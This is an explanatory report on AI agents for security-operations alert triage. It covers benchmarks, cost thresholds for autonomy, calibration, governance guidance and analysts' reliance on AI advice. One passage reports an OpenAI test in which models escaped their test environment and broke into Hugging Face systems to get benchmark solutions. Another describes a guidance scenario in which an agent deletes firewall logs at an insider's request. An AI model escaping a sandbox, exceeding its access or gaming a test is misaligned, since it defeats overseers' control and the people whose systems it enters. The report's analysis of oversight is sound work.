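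These scores go out of date quickly. The 44% in Wang and colleagues' study is an average over eleven models and several sets of logs. With full logs, GPT-6 Astra gathered enough evidence for 80.3% of the actions. A fixed set of starting queries alone provided enough for 16.4%, so the agent found most of that evidence through its own investigation.

The tests also measure different abilities. Every case in *LEGION* and in Wang and colleagues' study includes an attack, so these tests can show whether an agent investigates an intrusion well, but not whether it closes the right alerts, which is the decision most SOCs want to hand over to AI.

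A test can overstate how well a model detects attacks even if it includes harmless activity. Anand and colleagues split each log into stretches of about 400 lines and counted an attack as caught if the model flagged any stretch of its log. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught all five attacks in one dataset, but it also flagged 80% of the harmless stretches. A model that flagged 80% of stretches at random would have a 99% chance of catching even the attack with the shortest log, which had three stretches.

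A model that does well on one dataset may not do well on another. Llama 4 Maverick made no mistakes on the preprocessed logs that Anand and colleagues created in their laboratory, but it wrongly flagged 24 of 145 harmless stretches in logs from a larger public dataset. GPT-5 mini caught only two of five attacks in the laboratory logs and all five in the public ones. Changing the prompt helped some models and hurt others. Anand and colleagues therefore advise against using their benchmark to rank models, and suggest that developers use it to compare ways of building a particular system.

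An agent's average score can hide the attacks it handles badly. In *LEGION*, agents did well overall but struggled with slow frauds, in which legitimate-looking emails about invoices arrive over several weeks. They reached only 38–75% of the expected findings in those cases, usually because they noticed the first suspicious event but didn't trace what followed. By contrast, tripling the number of harmless events that resembled attacks lowered one agent's scores by at most two percentage points.

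None of this shows whether AI is better or worse than the people it would assist. *LEGION*'s comparison with human analysts is still in progress. Amazon's figures for analysts come from general operational data, not from the same 794 cases. Evidence from working SOCs is also limited. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts and found that only a small subset tested a system in production or in the field.

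### Verdicts a machine can confirm

A computer can confirm some security verdicts one at a time, so they need no sampling. For example, if an AI reports that a malformed file will crash an image viewer, a tester can open the file in an isolated copy of the program and see whether it crashes. If it does, the flaw is real, regardless of how the AI found or explained it. Wang and colleagues contrast their task with CyberGym, a benchmark that scores agents on reproducing flaws in a way that can be tested by running the program.

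No such test exists for "this alert is harmless", because a machine can often confirm that an attack or flaw exists but can seldom confirm that there is none. An analyst can only keep looking for an attack behind the alert until she is satisfied. Likewise, when the AI's verdict on software is negative, a failed attempt to reproduce a flaw doesn't show that the program is safe.

This makes false positives easier to eliminate than missed attacks. For example, if an agent flags a file as malware, software can run the file in isolation and record what it does. A harmless file may still look suspicious, and malware may stay inactive during the test, but a clear result shows whether the agent was right. When the agent closes an alert, there is often nothing to run in such a test.

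A team can narrow the gap by requiring the agent to name a harmless cause instead of reporting that it found nothing suspicious. If the agent attributes a burst of logins to a mail program that keeps reconnecting, a script can check which program made them. Tsegai and colleagues' redesigned system partly does this. It closes an alert only if it has positive evidence of harmless activity or considers the investigation complete enough. On average, it made 4.8 queries before closing an alert, compared with 2.3 before escalating one. But an LLM still decides whether the investigation is complete enough, and no machine can confirm that judgment.

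Confirming what caused an activity may not rule out an attack, since an intruder with a stolen password can use an ordinary mail program. *LEGION* includes a case in which an employee downloads many files before resigning. Every action uses valid credentials and permitted access, so checking each one separately would reveal nothing wrong. Agents reached only 52–72% of the expected findings.

Software can also check an agent's citations. Wang and colleagues wrote rules specifying which combinations of records establish each of the attacker's actions, and used a program to apply them to the agents' reports. With full logs, 70% of the actions needed at least two records. The researchers could write these rules because they knew what the attacker had done. In a real investigation, a script could confirm that the cited records exist and match the report's description of them, but it could not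 identify evidence the agent had failed to cite.

### Checking AI with other tools

When no decisive test exists, a team may give the AI the output of another security tool or have a second AI review the first AI's output. Either method can help only if the AI that receives the output detects the errors in it.

In Liu and Gao's code-auditing experiment, true notes from a program-analysis tool raised the LLMs' accuracy by only about two percentage points, which could have been chance. False notes saying that a safety check was present hurt accuracy much more than the true notes helped.

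The LLMs were mostly able to spot the false notes. When Liu and Gao asked one model to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. During an ordinary audit, it disputed far fewer of the assurances. Liu and Gao suggest that the model looks for a check that is reported missing but has reason to stop looking for one that is reported present. Printing the contradicting line of code beside the note did not help.

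Separate verification improved that model's verdicts, but during verification the model also refuted 45% of the tool's true warnings, compared with 2% of its true assurances. This did not measurably reduce accuracy with true notes in Liu and Gao's final test, but a reviewer with the same tendency in a SOC could discard real warnings. The reviewer's job would also be harder. The code given to the model contained everything needed to refute a false note, whereas the record that refutes a false assurance about an alert may be in a system the reviewer cannot search.

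Agreement between AIs is weaker evidence that a decision is correct than it seems. Tsegai and colleagues' five agent designs all missed the same 26 of 225 attack alerts. If their errors had been independent, they would have had about nine misses in common. All five used the same model and searched the same logs, so the overlap is unsurprising.

Disagreement among the five designs is more useful, because an attack that one design misses may be flagged by another. Together they flagged 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88%), while the best single design caught 60%. If a team had sent analysts every alert that at least one design flagged, the analysts would have read 27% of the queue. The redesigned system did better, catching 97% of the attacks and sending on only 18% of the queue, but a team that can't build one good design could compare several weaker ones.

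The redesigned system has its own internal reviewer, which overturned the first agent's verdict on 31 of the 1,247 alerts. All 31 reversals correctly removed false positives, so none caught an attack that the first agent had proposed to close. In a second test, with a different set of attacks, the system missed one attack alert because the first agent searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs. The search returned only the original alert, and the agents that challenged and judged the verdict accepted it on that evidence. If the first agent searches poorly, a reviewer that can't gather new evidence will tend to repeat its mistake.

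### What vendors claim

Most SOCs buy their AI, so much of the information about how well it works comes from the seller. Banstola and colleagues found little documentation beyond marketing material on how vendors' AI assistants for SOCs operate.

According to Bromiley, 69% of organisations carry out AI-specific assessments of third parties, up from 57% in 2025. Yet 47% "of that same pool" trust vendors to manage their own AI risk without auditing them, up from 27%. If "pool" means the organisations that carry out assessments, about a third of all those surveyed do both. If it means everyone surveyed, at least 16% do both.

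Bromiley plausibly concludes that the assessments must be form-filling exercises. But an organisation could also test a product's verdicts thoroughly without auditing how the vendor manages risk, and an audit might cover data protection in detail without measuring how many attacks the product misses. Many organisations may not know what to ask, since 54% of practitioners complained that there are no established frameworks for auditing AI.

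Simbian is an example of why a single figure from a vendor is hard to use. The best model scored 46% on Simbian's benchmark, but SecurityBrief US quotes the company's chief executive, Ambuj Kumar, as saying that Simbian achieves "95% accuracy in production enterprise environments" by surrounding the models with its own software. The software may well help, as Tsegai and colleagues' redesign did. But the difference between the two figures does not measure how much it helps, because the 46% is for finding attacks in raw logs and the 95% is for unspecified work at customers' sites. If "accuracy" means the share of alerts judged correctly, 95% is also unimpressive, because an AI that closed every alert in the illustrative queue would score 99.5%.

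Amazon published much more detail about its agent, so readers can check the figures. Amazon reports that the agent cleared 73.4% of harmless cases, or 234 of 319, but its separate rates for the four types of attack work out to only about 219, or 69%. The difference is modest, and the overall figure may be correct, but a buyer who saw only that figure would not know about the discrepancy. The breakdown also shows that the agent wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless cases involving suspicious files, which would matter a great deal to a SOC that gets many of them.

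A buyer should therefore ask for the four underlying counts: attacks caught, attacks missed, harmless alerts flagged and harmless alerts cleared. The buyer should also ask who decided which alerts were attacks and which version of the product was tested. Elastic publishes its models' results and updates them continuously, which is more than most buyers can expect. But those results come from Elastic's own installation, so customers whose logs differ would need to plant attacks in their own systems to find out whether the results hold there.

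## Deciding what AI may do without approval

A team that has measured how often its AI errs still has to decide which errors it can accept. The same AI may be accurate enough to disconnect a laptop without approval, but not a payment server. The decision depends largely on how much harm each mistake would cause and how much damage an attacker could do while a person reviews the case.

### The cost threshold

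Suppose an AI estimates that an alert has probability p of coming from an attack, and the team must either isolate the computer or leave it connected. Isolating a harmless computer costs C_FP, the cost of a false positive. Leaving a compromised one connected costs C_FN, the cost of a missed attack (false negative). If correct decisions cost nothing, the average costs are:

Isolating = (1 − p) × C_FP

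Leaving connected = p × C_FN

Isolating is cheaper when the first amount is smaller than the second, which works out to:

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500 and failing to stop an attack on it costs $49,500, isolating it is justified when the chance of an attack is above 500 ÷ 50,000, or 1%. For a server where both mistakes cost $50,000, the threshold is 50%. A 10% chance of an attack would therefore justify isolating the laptop but not the server.

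With a threshold as low as 1%, most isolations may be mistakes. The illustrative AI from earlier sections flags 99 alerts a day, 19 of them from attacks. If each flag were for a different laptop and had the same 19% chance of being right, the team should isolate all 99 under the formula. The 80 wrong isolations would cost $40,000, and the 19 right ones would prevent about $940,000 of damage. But 80 employees would lose their laptops every day, and they would probably get the feature switched off within a week. Each wrong action does more harm when wrong actions are frequent, and the formula doesn't account for this.

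The average cost of an attack is harder to estimate, because many intrusions cost little and a few cost as much as Capita's. If the true average were $5,000, the laptop threshold would be 9%.

### Passing the case to a person

A team can also send the alert to an analyst. Suppose this costs a fixed amount h, and that she answers at once and is always right. Referring the case is then the cheapest choice when:

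h ÷ C_FN < p < 1 − h ÷ C_FP

At $50 a case, the team should refer laptop alerts with a probability between 0.1% and 90%, and server alerts between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the AI would rarely isolate anything by itself.

Real analysts take time, and an attacker can use it. If waiting adds d to the cost of a real attack, the AI should act alone when:

p > (C_FP − h) ÷ (C_FP + d)

| Isolate without approval above | Laptop | Server |
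|---|---|---|
| No analyst available | 1% | 50% |
| Analyst answers at once | 90% | 99.9% |
| Waiting for the analyst costs $5,000 | 8% | 91% |
| Waiting for the analyst costs $20,000 | 2% | 71% |

A team might therefore reasonably give its AI more freedom at night, when fewer analysts are on duty. Capita took 58 hours to quarantine a device, so it would have had a strong case for isolating devices automatically. The table assumes that analysts never make mistakes. The more of the AI's errors they miss, the less useful it is to refer decisions to them.

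The lower limit, h ÷ C_FN, determines which alerts the AI may close without human review. Only one in 3,901 of the alerts the illustrative AI closes is a missed attack, so checking them all at $50 each would cost about $195,000 for each attack found. That is worth paying if a missed attack costs $1 million, but not if it costs $49,500.

### When the score is not a probability

All these thresholds assume that p is a true probability. A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. For example, 20% of the alerts scored at 20% should come from attacks. Calibrated reliance is a separate concept that describes how people use the AI's output.

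The rule can produce absurd results when confidence scores are uncalibrated. Canale's triage model gave every answer a confidence of 0.9, including when it classified an alert as harmless. Taken literally, 0.9 confidence that an alert is harmless means a 10% chance of an attack, which is above the laptop threshold. A team that applied the rule to those scores would isolate every laptop with an alert.

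Scores that were calibrated in testing can also be wrong in use. Suppose half the test cases were attacks, and 90% of the alerts scored at 0.9 came from attacks, which gives odds of 9 to 1. In a queue where only 0.5% of alerts come from attacks, the odds at that score fall to 9 × (0.005 ÷ 0.995), or about 0.045 to 1. An alert scored at 0.9 then has about a 4% chance of being an attack, even if attacks and harmless alerts look just as they did in the test.

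To measure calibration, a team groups alerts with known outcomes by score and compares each group's average score with its share of attacks. A chart of the results is called a reliability diagram, and a perfectly calibrated AI would produce a diagonal line. Here is an invented example with 1,000 alerts:

| Average score | Alerts | Attacks | Share that were attacks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 900 | 9 | 1% | 1 point |
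| 50% | 60 | 12 | 20% | 30 points |
| 90% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 30 points |

A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps, weighting each group by its number of alerts. Here it is only 3.9 points because 90% of the alerts are in the first group. Despite this low average, a team that isolated servers at a score just above 50% would be wrong about four times in five.

Low thresholds are especially hard to check. Nine attacks among 900 alerts are compatible with a true share from about 0.5% to 1.9%, so the team would need many more cases to tell whether those alerts belong above or below the 1% laptop threshold.

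The usual repair leaves the model alone and converts its scores. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to a set of alerts with known outcomes:

Calibrated probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

The team chooses the values of a and b that make the results match the outcomes most closely. Isotonic regression instead fits a series of steps that never go down as the score goes up. It can correct more kinds of error, but needs more cases. In the example, either method would move a score of 90% towards 60%.

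Neither method can improve a model that scores attacks below harmless alerts, because both keep the alerts in the same order, apart from ties. If every score is 0.9, the best correction is to replace them all with the overall share of attacks. The team also has to redo the correction when the model or the share of attacks changes.

### A study without analysts

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) tested calibrated scores and a cost threshold together in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*. They treated each connection in UNSW-NB15, a public benchmark of harmless and malicious network traffic, as an alert to escalate or close. They scored the alerts with logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They calibrated the logistic regression with a Platt-style curve and the random forest with isotonic regression.

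They assumed that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false positive, which gives an escalation threshold of 1 ÷ 11, or 9.1%. They compared this threshold with two rules that used uncalibrated scores. One rule escalated alerts that scored 50% or above. The other escalated at 70% and was meant to represent analysts who take raw scores at face value and escalate only high ones.

| Classifier | Rule | Missed attacks | False positives | Total cost |
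|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Raw score, 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Raw score, 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Calibrated, 9.1% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Raw score, 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Raw score, 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Calibrated, 9.1% | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

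The calibrated rule cut the total cost by 83% for logistic regression and 93% for the random forest, compared with the 50% rule. But it changed both the scores and the threshold, and Chowdhury and Tanvir did not test raw scores with a 9.1% threshold. Much of the gain may come from escalating more alerts when missed attacks count ten times as much. The 70% rule, which they describe as harmful, had a slightly lower total cost than the 50% rule for the random forest.

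Their method also includes a safeguard that escalates very uncertain alerts even if they fall below the threshold. It had no effect in this experiment because an alert counted as very uncertain when its probability was between 45% and 55%, far above the 9.1% threshold.

No real analysts took part. The three rules represented people looking at three different displays, and the 70% figure was an assumption about how people behave. Chowdhury and Tanvir plan a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners. Their results so far show that a threshold should reflect costs, but not that analysts who see calibrated scores will make better decisions.

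### Levels of autonomy

There are several arrangements between an AI that only advises and one that acts alone. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy, modelled on those used for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Investigate and respond by hand |
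| 1 | Ranks alerts and recommends actions | Decide and carry out the response |
| 2 | Prepares an action, such as isolating a server | Approve or reject it |
| 3 | Handles defined cases, such as removing phishing emails | Supervise and take the exceptions |
| 4 | Handles most incidents from start to finish | Audit decisions and set policy |

One product can work at several levels. An agent might block known malicious addresses at level 3 but need approval to isolate a server, so it helps buyers to ask which level applies to each action.

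Mohsin and colleagues also propose formulas for choosing the level. They treat trust (T) as a weighted average of explainability (E), performance history (P) and certainty, which is 1 minus uncertainty (U). Autonomy (A) then depends on trust, the complexity of the task (C) and its risk (R):

T = α₁E + α₂P + α₃(1 − U)

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R) × (1 − T)

All the quantities are meant to run from 0 to 1, and human involvement is 1 − A. For example, an autonomy of 0.4–0.6 corresponds to level 2, and 0.9–1.0 to level 4.

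Mohsin and colleagues did not derive the formulas from data. They give no method for scoring explainability, no values for the weights and no measurements of analysts' trust. They ran an AI assistant called CyberAlly in war games set in a simulated port, with four attackers against ten defenders, but these games did not test the formulas. They report that false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. They describe no comparison team that faced the same attacks without the assistant, so practice may explain some of the improvement. They base their account of growing trust on what analysts did and said.

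Some of the assumptions are also doubtful. If both λ weights are 0.5 and trust is 0.9, a task with the greatest possible complexity and risk gets an autonomy of 0.9, so the AI would handle it at level 4. By contrast, the cost threshold for a server stays high however much anyone trusts the AI. With equal α weights, an AI that explains itself perfectly and claims complete certainty would earn a trust of 0.67 even with the worst possible track record. People may come to trust a persuasive system this way, but that is a poor reason to give it more autonomy.

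### Reversible actions and wider permissions

A team can lower its thresholds by making mistakes cheaper. If staff can reconnect a wrongly isolated server within minutes, cutting the cost of the mistake from $50,000 to $5,000, the threshold without an analyst falls from 50% to 9%. The AI can then isolate the server first, and a person can review the case afterwards. In the war games, analysts supervised CyberAlly's automatic responses in this way and reversed some unintended blocks.

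An AI's mistake can be reversed only if somebody notices it. An employee whose laptop is wrongly cut off from the network will call the help desk, but nobody calls about an alert that the AI wrongly closed. Although reopening an alert takes one click, a wrong closure may be harder to undo in practice than a wrong isolation, because an intruder can copy data before anyone notices, and that theft can't be reversed.

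The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with the US agencies CISA and NSA and their counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It recommends that people approve high-impact actions in advance, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions those are. A person should also review any request to delete logs. In one scenario, an insider asks a software-updating agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

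Some of this advice is hard to apply in a SOC. The agencies recommend agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but security logs are full of sensitive data and containment can shut down a business. They also recommend that an uncertain agent stop and refer the case to a person. That is safe for an agent that pays invoices, but when a SOC agent stops, the intruder may carry on. With the invented costs above, isolating a laptop that has a 10% chance of being compromised still has the lowest expected cost, even though the case is very uncertain.

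In a later statement, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) is more encouraging about defensive uses. It calls agentic AI a potential "force multiplier" for defenders, but advises organisations to increase autonomy only as their confidence and assurance measures mature. The statement responded to an OpenAI test in which models tried to solve a cyber security benchmark. They broke out of the test environment, partly through a previously unknown software flaw, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, to obtain the solutions. OpenAI had deliberately run the test without its usual safeguards, so a SOC product would not normally behave like this. But the case shows why a team should enforce limits through permissions the agent cannot change, not just through instructions.

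*Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) describes limits on an AI that searches security logs. The AI proposes a search, and separate software checks it against approved templates, restricts the time period and number of rows, and runs it with read-only access. A person must approve sensitive searches. Even read-only searches can expose private data, run up costs or mislead an analyst.

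De La Cruz and colleagues propose widening the AI's role in stages. The AI would start with past cases and staged attacks, then move to a "shadow mode" much like parallel running, and only then enter limited production. This is sensible, but they present it as a design for managers to evaluate and do not claim to have shown that it works in production.

The evidence a team needs before dropping the approval step depends on the action. If waiting costs $5,000, analysts would have to confirm 32 of an agent's server isolation recommendations in a row as correct to show, with 95% confidence, that at least 91% are right. For laptops, where the threshold is 8%, two would be enough. These accuracy rates are averages, so the team should still check that the agent is reliable on its least certain recommendations. Success with laptops is also weak evidence of reliability on servers, where unusual activity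 is more often legitimate maintenance.

Permissions should be as easy to narrow as to widen. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent when it behaves unexpectedly. They also suggest requiring several agents to agree before a moderately risky action, and also requiring a person's approval for the riskiest actions. Agreement offers less protection if the agents share a model and logs, as the agents in Tsegai and colleagues' designs did.

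### How much teams delegate

SANS asked practitioners in which areas they were confident in AI decisions made "without human interaction". Bromiley reports these answers:

| Task | Share confident |
|---|---|
| Threat classification | 49% |
| Vulnerability prioritisation | 40% |
| Incident response | 37% |
| Alert triage and prioritisation | 37% |
| Confirming a real threat | 30% |
| Spotting abnormal behaviour | 29% |

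Respondents ticked every task that applied, so the 49% for threat classification shows how many people chose it, not how confident they were. No task was chosen by a majority. Bromiley attributes the differences to AI being better at structured classification than at novel cases that depend on context. The harm from mistakes could also explain part of the pattern, because misclassifying a threat is usually less harmful than missing it. Neither explanation accounts for why more respondents would let AI respond to incidents than would let it confirm that a threat is real, which should come first. Some respondents may have been thinking of routine responses to attacks that a person had already confirmed.

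Confidence is also not permission. Darktrace asked what AI was actually allowed to do in the respondent's SOC:

| AI's role in the SOC | All respondents | Chief information security officers | Threat analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts independently, including some remediation | 14% | 18% | 9% |
| Acts with human approval | 70% | 75% | 58% |
| Only recommends | 13% | 5% | 27% |
| No role in decisions | 2% | 2% | 2% |

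Most of these SOCs work at about level 2. Analysts were five times as likely as security chiefs to say that AI only recommends actions. Darktrace suggests that leaders overestimate how advanced their organisations are. This is plausible, but the two groups may also work at different kinds of organisation.

Figures for what sounds like the same thing range from 7% to 72%, depending on the survey.

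| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SANS | Their AI is "fully autonomous", with very little oversight | 7% of AI users |
| Darktrace | AI acts independently, including some remediation | 14% |
| Kai | Automated remediation without human approval | 32% |
| Arctic Wolf | Trust in AI for narrow actions, such as blocking an address | 53% |
| Torq | Comfort with autonomous AI up to medium severity | 72% |

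The first three figures describe what organisations do, and the last two describe what people say they would accept. Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) reports the figure from Kai, a security company whose survey is largely about finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Installing patches automatically is more familiar than letting AI respond to an intruder, and it may not involve AI at all.

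The Arctic Wolf figure, reported by SecurityInfoWatch, is that only 53% trusted AI with actions like blocking one address at a firewall. That is low for an action that is easy to reverse and usually does little harm if wrong. SecurityInfoWatch attributes the low trust to concerns about false positives, which have some basis because an address can belong to a customer or a cloud service that thousands of people share. But a team that can undo a block in minutes should probably let AI make one even when the probability of attack is fairly low.

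Torq found that only 3% of security leaders wanted human approval for everything. Between 92% and 97% were confident in AI for triage, containment and remediation, but only 35–37% used it for each. Torq, which sells such AI, blames a lack of trust, but leaders who say they are confident in AI but don't use it may face other obstacles, such as cost or missing connections between tools. "Medium severity" is also a poor guide to what AI should be allowed to do, because it describes the suspected attack, which may involve a server the business cannot run without.

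### Who answers for a wrong action

When an agent wrongly shuts down a server, those who might be at fault include the analyst on duty, the manager who set the threshold and the vendor. CISA (2026) listed "accountability gaps" among the risks of AI agents when it announced the joint guidance on 1 May. The guidance tells organisations to assign responsibility for an agent's errors clearly and to define legal accountability in their policies. It is general advice, not law, and does not specify who should be responsible. It refers readers to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) for industrial equipment, where a wrong action can have physical consequences.

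The US standards agency NIST has published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which covers the use of AI in cyber defence and was open for comment until 30 January 2026. According to Farmer and Abutouq's law firm summary of the draft, *Cybersecurity Insight*, organisations should name a human owner for an AI system's actions and define who approves AI-assisted defence actions. NIST held a workshop in January to inform the next draft, so the details may change.

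For Australian government agencies, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* similarly requires human accountability for an agent's outcomes, with records that auditors can trace back to the agent's actions. Such records are hard to produce when several agents contribute to a decision and each keeps its own log. The joint guidance therefore recommends giving every agent its own identity, combining the logs, and denying agents permission to alter them.

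The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including safety components of critical infrastructure. The recitals adopted in 2024 exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity from that category, so most SOC tools would probably not be subject to those duties. A tool that monitors employees' behaviour could still count as high-risk if the employer uses it to evaluate them. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not specify who pays for the damage if an agent takes down a server.

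Outsiders are likely to hold the organisation responsible for what its agent does. The UK regulator fined Capita for its slow response to a security alert, and a company whose agent had closed such an alert would have little reason to expect more leniency. The company might recover some of the cost from the vendor, depending on the contract.

Within the organisation, it makes sense to hold the person who set the threshold responsible for the errors it predictably causes. At a threshold of 1%, a wrongly isolated laptop does not necessarily mean that anything malfunctioned, because the team has accepted many such mistakes to stop a few attacks. The person who set the threshold should have to justify how they weighed wrongful isolations against missed attacks, and check that the scores are still calibrated. If the analyst on duty is blamed instead, she has a reason to require approval for every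 action, even when the delay gives an attacker more time.

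## How analysts use AI advice and how well they catch its errors

Most of the SOCs in Darktrace's survey let AI act only with a person's approval, which is a safeguard only if that person can tell right advice from wrong. In experiments people often can't, although specialists doing their own work seem to do better than volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks. Very few of the experiments tested working analysts on real alerts, so nobody knows how large the problem is in a SOC.

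### What a reviewer adds

Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases. A reviewer who corrects half of the errors but also overturns 5% of the 90 right verdicts removes 5 errors and adds 4.5. That leaves 9.5 errors, almost as many as the AI made alone. A better reviewer, who corrects 80% of the errors and overturns 2% of the right verdicts, leaves 2 of the original errors and adds 1.8, for a total of 3.8.

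If the AI errs in a share e of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share c of the errors and overturns a share o of the right verdicts, then:

Share of errors left = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × o

Review removes more errors than it adds only if e is greater than o ÷ (c + o). This threshold is 9.1% for the first reviewer and 2.4% for the second.

| Errors per 100 cases | No review | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
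|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong in 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| AI wrong in 5 | 5 | 7.3 | 2.9 |
| AI wrong in 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 2.2 |

Even a good reviewer can therefore make a very accurate AI's results worse. But the table counts all errors equally, whereas in a SOC a missed attack usually does far more harm than a false positive.

The other difficulty is the workload. Reviewing 4,000 alerts at three minutes each takes 200 hours a day, or 25 eight-hour shifts. The second reviewer could check the illustrative AI's 99 daily flags in about five of those hours. He would dismiss 64 of the 80 false positives, raising precision from 19% to 54%, but he would also dismiss a real attack every two or three days. Checking the 3,901 alerts the AI closed would take the other 195 hours. He would find the day's one missed attack four days out of five, and would also reopen 78 harmless alerts a day.

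If an analyst spends 8.6 hours a week overseeing AI, which is Torq's figure, and three minutes on each alert, they can review 172 alerts a week. A week's queue of 28,000 would need about 160 analysts. If ten analysts had to approve everything in the same hours, they would have 11 seconds for each alert. Their SOC could truthfully report that a person approves every decision, but the analysts would be exercising little judgement.

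### How researchers measure reliance

The reviewer's two rates measure how good the final decisions are, but not how the advice affected them. A reviewer who accepts a wrong verdict may have been misled by it, or might have made the same mistake without it. To tell these cases apart, researchers record a person's first judgement, show them the AI's advice, and then let them revise their answer.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define two ratios for experiments of this kind. Both use only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree at first. Suppose an analyst judges 100 alerts and the AI disagrees with her on 30:

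| First judgement | AI's advice | Ends up right | Ends up wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 12 (switches) | 8 (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | 7 (keeps her answer) | 3 (over-reliance) |

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first judgement and right advice in which she switches:

12 ÷ (12 + 8) = 60%

Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first judgement and wrong advice in which she keeps her answer:

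7 ÷ (7 + 3) = 70%

Suppose she and the AI both get 65 of the other 70 alerts right and 5 wrong. Alone, she would have scored 75% and the AI 85%. Together they score 84%. The advice has helped her, but the SOC would have done slightly better with the AI alone. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together beat either one alone. She would have met that standard by keeping nine of her ten right answers instead of seven.

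Two simpler measures don't account for whether the AI's advice was right. The switch fraction, one of several measures in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), is the share of disagreements in which a person adopts the AI's answer. Here it is 15 out of 30, or 50%, but an analyst who tossed a coin at every disagreement would also score about 50%. For judgements on a scale, such as a risk score, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "weight of advice", which is how far people move towards the AI's answer. An analyst who first puts the risk at 20%, sees the AI's 80% and settles on 50% has moved halfway.

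Adding the two ratios together can show whether an analyst is only guessing which advice to follow. Someone who can't tell right advice from wrong will switch equally often in both kinds of case, so the ratios will add up to about 100%. The analyst in the example scores 130%, so she has some ability to tell them apart.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people recruited online whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that the AI's advice was wrong half the time. People who saw the advice without explanations switched to the AI's answer in 30% of cases when it was right and 28% when it was wrong. They were mostly just reluctant to change their minds, although Schemmer and colleagues take their relative self-reliance of 71.9% as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. Added to their relative AI reliance of 29.6%, this gives a total of 101.5%, where 100% would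 mean switching equally often whether the advice was right or wrong. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised the total only to 108%. Participants scored around 55% with or without advice, little better than guessing, so they were badly placed to judge the advice.

The ratios also leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. An analyst who scored 100% on both ratios would still be wrong on the five alerts that she and the AI both misjudged. Such shared errors are easy to overlook, as they are in parallel running.

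Records of everyday use cannot supply the ratios, because they seldom show what an analyst would have decided alone. This is true of both the queries Singh and colleagues collected and the drafts Banstola and colleagues' analysts reused. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and they argue that scores from trust questionnaires do not reveal it. Twenty of those studies tested novices.

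### Experiments on security tasks

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring reliance on an LLM in security work. The researchers all work for CSIRO, a public agency, rather than a vendor. In one task, 34 people with varied academic and office backgrounds decided whether emails were phishing, meaning messages that trick people into revealing passwords or opening malware. In the other, 24 people who were studying or researching cybersecurity, none of them professional analysts, decided whether samples of network traffic showed an intrusion.

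Participants judged half the cases alone and half with an LLM they could question. The LLM was Llama2-7B, a small model, for phishing cases and GPT-4 for intrusion cases. Both models date from 2023 and are far behind current ones.

| Task | Measure | LLM alone | People alone | People with the LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Precision | 60% | 73% | 77% |
| Phishing | Recall | 100% | 91% | 94% |
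| Intrusion | Precision | 100% | 73% | 78% |
| Intrusion | Recall | 50% | 59% | 75% |

On each task, people using the LLM scored higher on a combined measure of precision and recall than either people alone or the LLM alone. A SOC would want this result from human review, but each participant judged only three emails or two traffic samples with the assistant. Chance could easily explain the gains on phishing and could also explain the larger gain in recall on intrusions. Everyone did the intrusion task alone first, so practice may also have helped.

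Across both tasks, participants dropped a wrong answer for correct advice 28 times and kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 14 times, so relative AI reliance was 67%. They also dropped a correct answer for wrong advice 8 times. Relative self-reliance can't be calculated because Tariq and colleagues' categories omit cases where people kept a correct answer against wrong advice.

Participants made 28 helpful switches and eight harmful ones, but the assistants were not often wrong, so there were few chances to be misled. In the intrusion task, 56% of GPT-4's answers were right, 31% were inconclusive and 13% were wrong. If those percentages refer to the 48 sessions that Tariq and colleagues analysed, GPT-4 was wrong about six times, and in five cases a participant abandoned a right answer to follow it. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that people with some security training almost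 never resisted wrong advice on an unfamiliar task.

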